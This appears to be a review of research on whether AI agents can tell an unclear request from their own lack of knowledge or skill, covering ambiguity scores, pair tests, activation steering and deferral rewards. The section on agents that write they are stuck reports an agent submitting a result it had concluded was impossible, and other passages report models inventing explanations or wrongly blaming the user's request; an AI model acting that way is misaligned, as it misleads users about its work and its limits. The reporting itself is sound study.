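### When ignorance changes the ambiguity score

Nahum and colleagues argue that methods such as ICE get ambiguity wrong because they measure it through the model's answers. An answer depends on what the model knows as well as on how it interprets the input, so a lack of knowledge can lower or raise the ambiguity score, a problem they call epistemic leakage.

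The score is too low when a model gives the same answer to different readings of a question because it lacks knowledge. If a model has information only about the 2016 *Jungle Book* film, it may answer "Scarlett Johansson" even when the question specifies the 1967 film. Both parts of the ICE formula are then zero, as they would be for a clear question that the model answers perfectly.

Leakage raises the score when two supposed readings mean the same thing but the model responds to them differently. For instance, the dermatitis agent might always return 4,000 for "patients who are now over 18" and 1,500 for "patients whose current age exceeds 18", because the wording changes which diagnosis codes it picks. ICE would report 1 bit of ambiguity and no model uncertainty, even though the request is clear and the difference comes from the agent's choice of codes.

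Taparia and colleagues' measure of ambiguity depends entirely on this second effect. Their method rewrites a question in five ways that keep its meaning, and treats the entropy of the answers as input ambiguity. If the rewrites do keep the meaning, any variation between the answers comes from the model's sensitivity to wording. The same variation could therefore lead one system to ask the user for clarification and another to hand the task over.

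Nahum and colleagues propose a method that leaves the answers out. It generates interpretations, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. An optional step estimates how likely each interpretation is. This step matters because if there are two interpretations and 95% of users mean the same one, the entropy is only 0.29 bits and a clarifying question may not be worth asking. In their example, someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill usually means the US bill, even though Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar bills.

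On three benchmarks covering trivia, questions about images and database requests, the best version of the method detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that used answers. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens, and its scores correlated much less with measures of the model's own uncertainty. The gain in AUROC is small, and 0.63 is still low. The method also can't detect a lack of skill without generating answers, so a system that needs to identify both causes would still have to generate them.

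Comparing the answers under each interpretation can help an agent decide whether to ask for clarification. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, but Nahum and colleagues note that both interpretations may lead to the same building. If so, an agent that compared only the interpretations would treat the question as ambiguous and ask for clarification that wouldn't change its answer.

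### Missing and invented readings

All of these methods, with or without answers, depend on the model that writes the readings. If it has information about only one *Jungle Book* film, it will write only one reading, and the ambiguity score will be zero. A weak model may also produce readings that no user would intend. When Tang and colleagues had models list possible answers more times in CircleClar, results on AmbigQA-HQ improved for the GPT models but worsened for the smaller Qwen models, perhaps because small models mainly add invalid answers.

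Using a stronger model to write the readings reduces both problems. Hou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write readings for GPT-3.5. When they replaced GPT-4 with a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the job, the AUROC on AmbigQA fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. But a stronger writer can do most of the detection by itself. In the experiments by Walha and colleagues, GPT-4o could reply "No clarification needed". The system had only one version of the question in those cases, so the ambiguity part was zero whatever the smaller model answered. Some of the method's success therefore reflects GPT-4o's own judgement about which questions were ambiguous. The simplest score Nahum and colleagues tried, the number of clarifications the model writes, relies on that kind of judgement alone.

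### Predicting failure and identifying the cause

Predicting failure isn't the same as identifying its cause, so the published tests support different conclusions, depending on what the score had to predict:

| Method | What the score had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ICE (Hou and colleagues) | Whether the request was labelled ambiguous | 0.72 on AmbigQA, 0.81 on AmbigInst |
| Spectral Uncertainty | Whether the request was labelled ambiguous | 0.60–0.69 on AmbigQA, 0.74–0.86 on AmbigInst |
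| Readings only (Nahum and colleagues) | Whether the request was labelled ambiguous | 0.63 on average |
| INTENT-SIM | Whether a clarification would improve the output | 0.50–0.63 |
| CLUES, instability score | Whether the agent failed | 0.63–0.76 with prepared readings, 0.65 with generated ones |
| Paraphrases (Taparia and colleagues) | Whether the answer was wrong | 0.33–0.76 |

Hou, Walha, Nahum and their colleagues checked one of the causes directly by comparing their ambiguity scores with labels. Some of those labels are faulty, as the errors in AmbigQA show, so the scores' true performance could be somewhat better or worse. Zhang and Choi came closest to testing what an agent needs to know before it asks, and their results were among the lowest. The CLUES experiments show that the instability score can predict failure, but not that the failures in its "ambiguous" group came from ambiguity.

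None of these studies tested whether the spread of answers within a single interpretation identifies tasks that the agent lacks the skill to do. Walha and colleagues tested only total uncertainty as a predictor of wrong answers. Taparia and colleagues did test a separate score for gaps in knowledge, based on disagreement between five differently trained versions of a model. On trivia questions, that score's AUROC for predicting errors was 0.50, no better than chance.

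Researchers could test both halves of the formula with agents of known skill and tasks that exist in complete and incomplete versions, such as those in HiL-Bench. Restoring the missing details should lower the ambiguity score and leave the spread within readings about the same. Using a more skilled agent should lower the spread within readings and leave the ambiguity score about the same. Hou and colleagues ran part of this test when they applied ICE a second time, to questions it had already clarified, and the ambiguity score fell sharply. They didn't report whether the spread within readings stayed the same.

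## Separating the two causes from repeated answers and internal activations

Some methods look for the cause in how an agent's answers relate to each other, or in the numbers a model computes while it processes the request. These methods don't depend on a model to write out the right interpretations.

### The pair test

A student who knows the material gains nothing from looking at a neighbour's paper. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a test in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model on questions that each have two independent, trusted answers, such as those from two human experts. The model predicts one answer, then sees it and predicts the other. If seeing the first answer improves its prediction of the second, the model lacked something that the experts knew.

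Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The coin may be fair, or it may be a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, and the model doesn't know which side is doubled. If the first flip lands heads, the model should still predict a 50% chance of heads on the next flip for the fair coin, but 100% for the trick coin. A model that saw only one flip of each coin couldn't learn the difference, because half the flips would be heads either way.

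The same test could separate the two 50/50 cases in the dermatitis example. Suppose two epidemiologists independently answer each training question. If the question is unclear and each picks a reading at random, seeing that one reported a total of 4,000 doesn't help an agent predict the other's total. If the question is clear, both report the right total, so an agent that doesn't know the diagnosis codes can predict one's answer better by copying the other's.

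Johnson and colleagues measure the model's confidence in an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$C(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid y, x)}$$

The numerator is the probability of $y$ given only the question. The denominator is its probability when the model is also shown $y$ as someone else's answer. The confidence in heads is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the fair coin and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the trick coin. If the model's predictions of pairs are well calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies, then the experts would never give at most 10% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9. After training, the model can be shown its own answer, so nobody has to supply a second one.

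In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of pi. A digit can be described in many ways, so the model's answers vary even when it has learned the digit. The model hadn't learned digit 2,506. After it saw the statement that this digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N, its probability of repeating that statement rose about tenfold, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.09. Its confidence that the digit was even was 0.53, which is sensible because about half of all digits are even. Some confidence values were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

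They also tested the method on small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. Models trained on pairs estimated their own errors better than five other methods did. Their estimates had a calibration error of 0.009 or 0.018, depending on the type of model, compared with 0.039 for the best alternative, a group of eight separately trained models.

The pair test can confuse an unclear task with an unskilled agent because it counts anything the experts know and the model doesn't as missing knowledge, which can include what the user meant. In another of the experiments, a model imitated experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew where the ice was unsafe, but the model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, one expert's route helped the model predict the other's, so the test flagged routes across the ice as doubtful. This was right for safety,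 but the model lacked information about the situation, not skill. Similarly, if both epidemiologists had asked the user which age "over 18" meant, their totals would agree, and the test would wrongly count an unclear question as a gap in the agent's knowledge. The test can separate the two causes only if the experts see no more than the agent sees.

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extended the method from two answers to any number. They proved that a model calibrated in this way estimates the aleatoric part correctly on average over all inputs that get the same prediction, though the estimate for any single request can still be wrong. They also showed that needing several answers per input is unavoidable, which rules out data such as patient outcomes, which happen only once. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?*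 (2025) applied the pair test to numerical predictions and likewise found that a model trained on one answer per input can estimate only the total uncertainty. Collecting pairs for long agent tasks would be expensive, because two people would have to do each training task independently.

### Repeating an answer in the prompt

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, apply similar reasoning to a model that is already trained. They repeat a question with an earlier answer added to the prompt and check whether the model's next answer depends on it. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) describes two 2024 studies that found models copy information from the prompt more when they lack knowledge, but not when a question has several valid answers.

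This test needs no paired training data, but it lacks the pair test's guarantee, which relies on a model that has learned to predict pairs of real answers. An ordinary chatbot might copy a suggested answer because its training made it agreeable. The suggestion can also clarify the task. If the dermatitis agent sees "4,000" in the prompt, it may reasonably infer that the user means age today and give that total.

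Other researchers compare the answers of several models. *Uncovering Confident Failures* and *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treat variation within one model's answers as aleatoric and any extra disagreement between models as epistemic. If one model always reports 4,000 patients and another always reports 1,500, neither seems uncertain alone, but at least one may be wrong. In *Uncovering Confident Failures*, adding the disagreement between models helped predict errors. This disagreement is weaker evidence of what caused the uncertainty, because two models that each settle on a different reading of an unclear question will also disagree.

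### Varying one thing at a time

Taparia and colleagues score ambiguity and knowledge gaps by changing the wording of the question or the version of the model. For their third score, they keep both the same and draw five answers at random. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B correctly named John Astin as the voice of Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons when it always picked the most probable next token, but sometimes named Ted Cassidy when it picked tokens at random. The system doesn't need a clarifying question or an expert in this case, since it could just choose its words less randomly.

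The table shows how well each score predicted wrong answers, measured by AUROC:

| Model and task | Different wordings | Different model versions | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B, maths | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

On trivia, the wording and sampling scores both helped predict errors. The model was wrong 17% of the time when both were low and 83% when both were high. But Taparia and colleagues didn't compare any of the scores with labelled causes, and they acknowledge that an ambiguous question can also make randomly sampled answers vary. The knowledge score may have failed on trivia because the five versions probably had the same gaps in knowledge. They came from the same model and training data, and differed only in the random seed used to train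 a small add-on.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's answers vary with the wording of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) measures much the same variation but calls it epistemic, on the grounds that a good model should respond similarly to questions with the same meaning. That label seems more accurate, since rewording an unclear question without changing its meaning leaves it just as unclear.

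*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores for unclear questions and missing knowledge. For the first, the researchers have a model rewrite a question 20 times and measure how widely the rewrites spread in meaning. For the second, they measure the same spread across sampled answers. Both scores did better than the alternatives they tried. But they tested the question score on whether questions were ambiguous and the answer score on whether answers were false, using different datasets, so the experiments don't show whether the question score stays low when a clear question is beyond the model's knowledge. They also note that the answer score reflects the model's limitations only after ambiguity has been ruled out.

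### A second model that reads the answers

Entropy measures only how much the answers agree, but their wording often contains clues to why they differ. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give the example of a model that named two different people as prime minister of Canada in 1920. The answers naming Arthur Meighen mentioned that he took office in July, and those naming Robert Borden mentioned that he served until July. The model knew the facts, but the question didn't specify which part of the year. The identification problem doesn't rule out this kind of diagnosis, because it uses the question and the explanations as well as the spread of answers.

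Nan and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 each question ten times and kept the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.89 bits, slightly more than that of a seven-to-three split. OpenAI's o1-mini then read all ten answers to each remaining question. The prompt attributed the answers to a person called Tom and asked whether the question was unclear, Tom lacked knowledge, or both. The questions came from AmbigQA (2,002 questions) and OpenBookQA (500 multiple-choice questions on elementary school science).

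Nobody had labelled the true cause of the model's uncertainty on each question, so the study has no accuracy figure. Instead, Nan and colleagues had a model clarify each question, asked it again and measured how much the entropy fell:

| o1-mini's diagnosis | AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 37% | 42% | 67% | 28% |
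| Both | 28% | 32% | 54% | 24% |
| Missing knowledge | 24% | 30% | 52% | 24% |

Clarification helped most when o1-mini had called the question unclear, as it should if the diagnoses are informative. The order was the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. But the differences are small, and clarification shouldn't help much if the only problem is missing knowledge. Some of the drop in variation probably occurred because the researchers kept questions whose first ten answers varied a lot, and another ten would tend to vary less even without a clarification. Nan and colleagues didn't report what happened when they asked the original questions again. The clarifications may also have added useful facts.

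Some individual diagnoses are doubtful too. One question was whether slope measures the difference in elevation from top to base of a penny, a tower, a pyramid or a box. The model's answers were split between the tower and the pyramid, and the diagnosis was that the question was unclear. But one answer for the tower included the false claim that a pyramid has no continuous incline, which suggests that the model also lacked knowledge.

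When the diagnosis includes missing knowledge, the second model also names the missing concept. Nan and colleagues tested this on difficult physics and chemistry questions by searching the web for the concept and adding a passage about it to the question. On the physics questions that GPT-4o was unsure about, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72%. When o1-mini wrote the passage instead, accuracy rose only from 36% to 50%, so the web search may have supplied more than the missing concept.

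They also checked 40 questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 wrong with the extra passage, usually because of faulty logic or mistakes in long calculations. These failures are closer to a lack of skill than a lack of facts. Similarly, an agent that can't link two database tables might still fail after reading a passage that explains how to link them.

### Signals of ambiguity inside the model

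A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these numbers before it writes an answer. They could reveal ambiguity that doesn't show in the answer, because models can often recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked, but still answer it directly.

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Duan and colleagues looked for such a signal with linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations. The probes could detect ambiguous questions, and very few neurons (single positions in the list of activations) carried most of the signal. When the researchers changed these neurons' activations, the models shifted from answering directly to abstaining, for instance by asking for clarification.

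The neurons therefore affect what a model does, and don't merely correlate with ambiguity. But the study covered only three models and two datasets, and the paper warns that the method is sensitive to the prompt and may not transfer to other subjects. Comparing ambiguous questions with clear ones also can't show whether the same neurons would respond to a clear question that the model can't answer.

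### Directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares the two causes within the same model, using pairs of questions that differ in only one part. Removing the year from "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" makes the question ambiguous. To test missing knowledge, the paper replaces the title in "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with an invented one, which makes the question unanswerable. It also uses pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

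They used 64 pairs of each kind to find what they call an abstention direction. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers and represents each token as 2,560 numbers at each layer. For a given layer, they averaged the activations at the end of the questions that call for abstention, and subtracted the average for the matching questions that don't:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{abstain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{answer}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

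Dividing by the length of $r$ leaves only its direction. Because the questions in a pair are nearly identical, most differences in topic and phrasing cancel out. Directions computed from unpaired questions had weaker effects.

To test whether a direction influences behaviour, they used activation steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

$$x' = x + m\,\hat{r}$$

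A positive $m$ pushes the model towards abstaining, and a negative $m$ towards answering. For example, Qwen3-4B was asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance and confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. Random directions had no clear effect, so the change didn't come just from disturbing the model.

The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity:

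$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The most effective ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions, which came from neighbouring layers, had a similarity of only 0.163, an angle of about 81 degrees. That is still more than chance would produce, since random directions in a space this large usually have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The model therefore seems to represent the two causes mostly separately, with a small part in common.

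The effects on behaviour overlapped more than this number might suggest. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made Qwen3-4B abstain less often on questions about invented entities, and steering along the missing-knowledge direction changed how often it abstained on ambiguous questions. Even a small overlap can matter if the steering is strong. Moving the activations 16 units along the ambiguity direction, the strength used in the main experiment, also moves them about 2.6 units along the missing-knowledge direction ($16 \times 0.163$). Itai and colleagues tried strengths as low as 2 and found that weak steering had noticeable effects.

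Joad and colleagues (2026) studied several kinds of refusal, including refusals of underspecified requests and of requests beyond a model's capabilities. Each kind had a distinct direction in the models' activations, but steering along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. One explanation is that separate signals for different problems feed into a shared mechanism for declining. If so, an observer could learn more about the cause from those signals than from the decision to decline.

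Itai and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and they counted a clarifying question the same as "I don't know". The abstention rates therefore don't show whether the ambiguity direction specifically makes a model ask questions, or whether the missing-knowledge direction specifically makes it admit ignorance.

### Why ambiguity is harder to read

Steering shows that a direction can control behaviour, but diagnosis requires clearly different activations for the two kinds of question. Itai and colleagues measured this difference with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the gap between two groups' averages with the spread inside each group. The ratio peaked at 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for invented entities. For ambiguity, it did not rise notably in the middle layers, where steering worked best.

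They suggest this is because an invented name or a harmful action is itself the reason to abstain, whereas an ambiguous question may only lack a word. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) offer a possible mechanism for unknown names. The model they studied tended to refuse by default, and internal signals for familiar entities switched that tendency off. An invented title wouldn't trigger those signals. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has no equivalent cue, because the title is familiar. If Qwen3-4B had learned of only one film with that title, it would probably represent the two versions of the question similarly.

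This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about ambiguity neurons. If only a few neurons carry the signal, a trained probe can find them, but they may barely affect a measure of overall separation.

Using invented entities is also a poor way to simulate a lack of skill. The dermatitis agent can recognise every word in its request and still fail to link the tables. The missing-knowledge direction might detect an unfamiliar disease, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would detect poor database skills. Itai and colleagues also tested the causes separately, so they didn't check whether both signals appear when a question is ambiguous and about something the model doesn't know.

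They tested only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, on short questions in English. In long tasks, the problem may not be visible at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found far fewer of the gaps in HiL-Bench's database tasks when it couldn't explore the databases, so a monitor that read activations only at the end of the original request would miss many of them. It would have to read activations throughout the task, and the directions might change as the agent's context fills with code and error messages.

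Reading activations also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic and OpenAI could use these methods on their own agents, but a hospital that uses those agents through an online service could not.

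## Whether the agent can name the reason itself

A hospital that can't read an agent's activations can still ask the agent why it stopped. If the agent reliably answered "I don't know which age you mean" or "I can't link these tables", nobody would need repeated sampling or probes. Even without an explanation, asking for clarification suggests that the request is unclear, and abstaining suggests that the agent lacks knowledge.

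### Letting a model read its own answers

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* introduces Belief-Augmented Generation (BAG), in which a model answers a question ten times, then gets a new prompt containing the question and all ten answers to help it choose a response. If the answers agree, it should answer the question. If they address different readings, it should ask which one the user means, and if they contradict each other on the facts, it should abstain. Phrases in the answers, such as "in the US" or "in Canada", can help it tell these cases apart.

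The researchers tested three versions of the prompt on AmbigQA. When a model asked for clarification, Gemini 2.5 Flash played a user with one reading of the question in mind. In a two-round version, BAG+, the model then produced ten more answers and chose between answering and abstaining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The middle column shows results for models that had the same choice of responses but did not see their ten answers.

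| Model | Ordinary answer | Instructions only | BAG+, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 33.9 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| OLMo2 13B | 45.3 | 46.8 | 55.6 |
| OLMo3 7B | 24.7 | 29.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1 | 34.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

The average gain over ordinary answers was 12.4 points after one round and 18.5 after two. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever prompt worked best for each model. They also exclude the questions on which a model abstained, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. Declining them is sensible, and it accounts for most of the gain in the Qwen3 models, but a model can do it without knowing why it is unsure.

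The researchers also checked whether each model's choices were faithful to its ten answers. With BAG, Qwen3 14B and Gemini usually answered when their answers had low entropy, and clarified or abstained more as entropy rose. With instructions only, their choices didn't follow the entropy. OLMo3 and Qwen3 8B behaved similarly, but the OLMo2 models didn't, perhaps because they are worse at following instructions. But a model could be faithful in this sense and still confuse the two causes.

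The questions each model chose to clarify are better evidence. Of those Gemini clarified, 64% were labelled ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly and 45% of those on which it abstained. For OLMo2 7B, the shares were 55%, 53% and 54%, so its choice was almost unrelated to ambiguity. Seeing the ten answers may have made Gemini worse at this, because 77% of the questions it clarified were ambiguous when it was given only instructions. One of the three BAG prompts asked models to consider whether different readings of the question could explain their different answers, and they could almost always think of some.

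The models were better at recognising which questions were hard for them. Gemini's ordinary answers were right on 67% of the questions it chose to answer, 34% of those it chose to clarify and 20% of those it abstained on.

The researchers conclude that it remains difficult to distinguish when to clarify from when to abstain. Tang and colleagues later used the number of interpretations a model can answer as the standard for this choice. By that standard, BAG did little better in most settings than always choosing the same response.

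BAG also depends on how much the model writes. When the researchers asked for short answers, the responses were up to ten times shorter with little loss of accuracy, but they often left out the phrases that showed which interpretation the model was using.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Without BAG or special instructions, the same six models clarified or abstained on only 3% of questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* investigates whether models stay silent because they don't notice the ambiguity. Ten models answered 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them labelled ambiguous, and in a separate prompt judged whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then checked the answers for clarifying questions. These are the results for six of the models:

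| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

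Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 4.9% of them.

The title overstates the models' ability, though, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B did so almost as often as for ambiguous ones, so its verdict was nearly worthless. When GPT-4o called a question ambiguous, the chance that the annotators had also labelled it ambiguous rose only from 58% to 64%. It even called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although each rewrite spelled out a single reading. AmbigQA's faulty labels can explain some of this, but the judging prompt probably contributed. The prompt defined a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different entities, times or contexts, and someone who looks hard enough can find such a possibility in most questions. An agent asked "Was the request unclear?" may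 be similarly inclined to say yes.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. The researchers suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. Agents collect this kind of material as they work, so they may become less likely to ask as a task goes on.

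Models are much better at finding gaps when they know to look for them. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed or blurred details in 750 programming problems and encouraged eleven coding agents to ask for clarification. The agents' first replies covered 77% to 87% of the key points that needed clarifying. But every problem had a gap, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agents would find fault with a clear one.

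### Agents that write that they are stuck

An agent working on a long task often writes down its reasoning, which may include reasons it never gives the user. Elfeki and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort more than 3,600 failures in HiL-Bench runs into problems with tools, logic and "alignment", which here means pursuing the wrong goal or making up information. One type of alignment failure is submitting a result despite clear evidence that it is wrong.

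In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment failures on the database tasks, the agent recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted anyway. In the standard example, it concluded that the task was impossible and submitted an empty result. The GPT models more often pursued the wrong goal from the start, and an agent that hasn't noticed a gap can't name it as the reason for its trouble. For example, when a user asked for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 Pro dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

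The 45% is only nine of 20 failures, all from runs in which the agent had no tool for asking questions. When it had one, the figure was eight of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These samples are too small to show that Claude differs from the other models when it can ask for help. The classifications are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4, which classified the failures, gave nearly the same labels in two runs (a kappa of 0.93), but it could have made the same mistakes both times. Elfeki and colleagues checked random samples by hand and revised the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreements, but they don't report a figure for how well its labels matched people's.

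An agent that calls a task impossible may not have identified the cause. These tasks were impossible only because they lacked details the user could have supplied, and Opus 4.6 solved most of the database tasks when it had all the details. Yet a reader of its reasoning could easily have concluded that the work was too hard for it.

### Blaming the wrong cause

An agent's stated reason can mislead in two ways. The agent may blame the request for its own lack of skill, and the user then spends time clarifying a request that was already clear. Or it may present a gap in the request as its own uncertainty. If the dermatitis agent reports a total and adds only "I'm not very confident in this figure", the user may look for a better agent when they only needed to specify the age.

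Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested for these errors directly in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*. Their benchmark, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases in which a model's difficulty comes from a missing document, an ambiguous query or its own limited ability. They assigned the causes mostly by withholding and restoring information, and attributed a failure to limited ability if the model already had documents containing the answer. The tested models had to choose between searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step. The table shows how often the models chose the remedy that matched the cause.

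| Model | Missing document | Ambiguous query | Limited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 85% | 14% |

All four models tended to ask the user, whatever the cause. In one example, a model given a clear request for yoga classes in New York and an irrelevant document about classes in London might ask whether the user meant London. Always asking the user would have been right in 38% of cases, while the six models in the main comparison were right in 41% to 55%.

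The opposite error was less common, as it was for Qwen 2.5 72B in *When2Call*. GPT-4o attributed 24% of the ambiguous queries to another cause, and Llama 3 did so for 3%.

This is good evidence that these models too often treated the request as the problem, but choosing a remedy isn't the same as giving a reason. A model might ask the user about a clear but difficult question because it expects a person to know the answer. "Reason step by step" is also a poor sign of inability, since it implies that the model can still succeed. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o's figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of 41%, while the paper reports 49% elsewhere. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

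The BAG experiments include an example of the first error. A model sometimes invented film adaptations to explain why its answers named different actors for the same character. Asking which adaptation the user meant would accurately reflect the model's answers, but the user couldn't answer the question.

An agent's follow-up question can show why it needs help better than the reason it gives. Liu and colleagues had models write a follow-up question, then used it to identify the cause. If the question only repeats the original request, the model probably lacks ability. If the question has one factual answer, the model needs a document, and if several answers are possible, it needs clarification from the user. To separate the last two cases, they showed the model a possible answer and told it to give a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model that has seen "New York" can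 easily offer "London". When the question asks for a fact the model doesn't know, it tends to repeat the answer it was shown. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy in identifying the cause from 49% to 61% and Llama 3 70B's from 41% to 55%.

### Stated confidence and written reasoning

Other studies compare what models write with how sure they are, which is easier to measure than the cause of their doubt. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models often gave decisive answers even when they were very uncertain. Telling them to express doubt helped, but their tone still matched their confidence only weakly. Asking models to rate their confidence with a number isn't much better. Nan and colleagues compared ways to predict GPT-4o's errors on three datasets and found an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66 for its stated confidence and 0.69 to 0.83 for agreement among its answers. This is partly why they looked for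 the causes of doubt in sets of answers. They attributed those answers to "Tom" because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

A model may express doubt in its written reasoning without acting on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-Reasoner acknowledged uncertainty in its reasoning but rarely abstained, even when wrong answers carried a penalty. In an example from a set of school maths problems, a model cited the penalty and "the ambiguity in the problem" when choosing the safest reply. Such problems usually have one intended reading, so the difficulty may have come from the model's lack of skill rather than the problem's wording.

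But self-reports do contain some information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict when four models would abstain, even after accounting for a calibrated measure of their confidence. Stated confidence was worse than the calibrated measure at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's self-report can therefore be more useful for predicting its behavior than for judging its ability.

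None of these studies tests whether a reason such as "your request is unclear" is what made an agent stop. A direct test would remove the stated obstacle and run the agent again. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that tests failures of customer-service agents in a similar way. Where possible, it replays a failed case, changing the model, the instructions or the tools one at a time, and it keeps an "unknown" label if it can't isolate the cause. Replays take time and computing power, but an agent's stated reason could help decide which change to try first.

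## Why one reward for all deferrals gives the wrong incentives

Training can change how often an agent defers and why. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If every deferral earns the same score, the agent gains nothing by distinguishing an unclear task from one it can't do.

### The threshold for deferring

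Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $w$ points, and any deferral earns $d$ points and ends the attempt. An agent with probability $p$ of success earns $p - (1-p)w$ on average if it tries. Deferring pays better when that is less than $d$, or equivalently when

$$p < \frac{d + w}{1 + w}.$$

With $w = 1$, the agent should defer when its chance of success is below 50% if deferring earns nothing, or below 75% if deferring earns half a point. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that can decline to answer.

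The formula depends on the agent's situation only through $p$. Suppose one agent writes perfect database queries but can't tell which of two ages "over 18" refers to, and users mean each equally often. Another agent gets a request that specifies the age, but it links the tables correctly only half the time. Both have a 50% chance of success, so both should try if the threshold is below 50% and defer if it is above. Changing $w$ or $d$ moves the threshold by the same amount for both agents.

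The two agents need different help, though. Let $r$ be the probability that an agent picks the reading the user meant, and $s$ the probability that it then does the work correctly. If the wrong reading always gives a wrong result, $p = rs$. The first agent has $r = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, and the second has $r = 1$ and $s = 0.5$. Now suppose that a clarifying question settles the reading at a cost of $c$ points of the user's time. A handover costs $h$ and goes to an expert who never makes a mistake but can't talk to the user. With $w = 1$, the average results are:

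| | Try alone | Ask, then try | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Able agent, two readings** | 0 | $1 - c$ | $-h$ |
| **Unskilled agent, clear task** | 0 | $-c$ | $1 - h$ |

Asking a question can gain the first agent up to a full point but wastes the second agent's time, while handing the task over helps only the second agent. A single reward $d$ would put the same number in all four deferral cells.

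### Too much reward and too little

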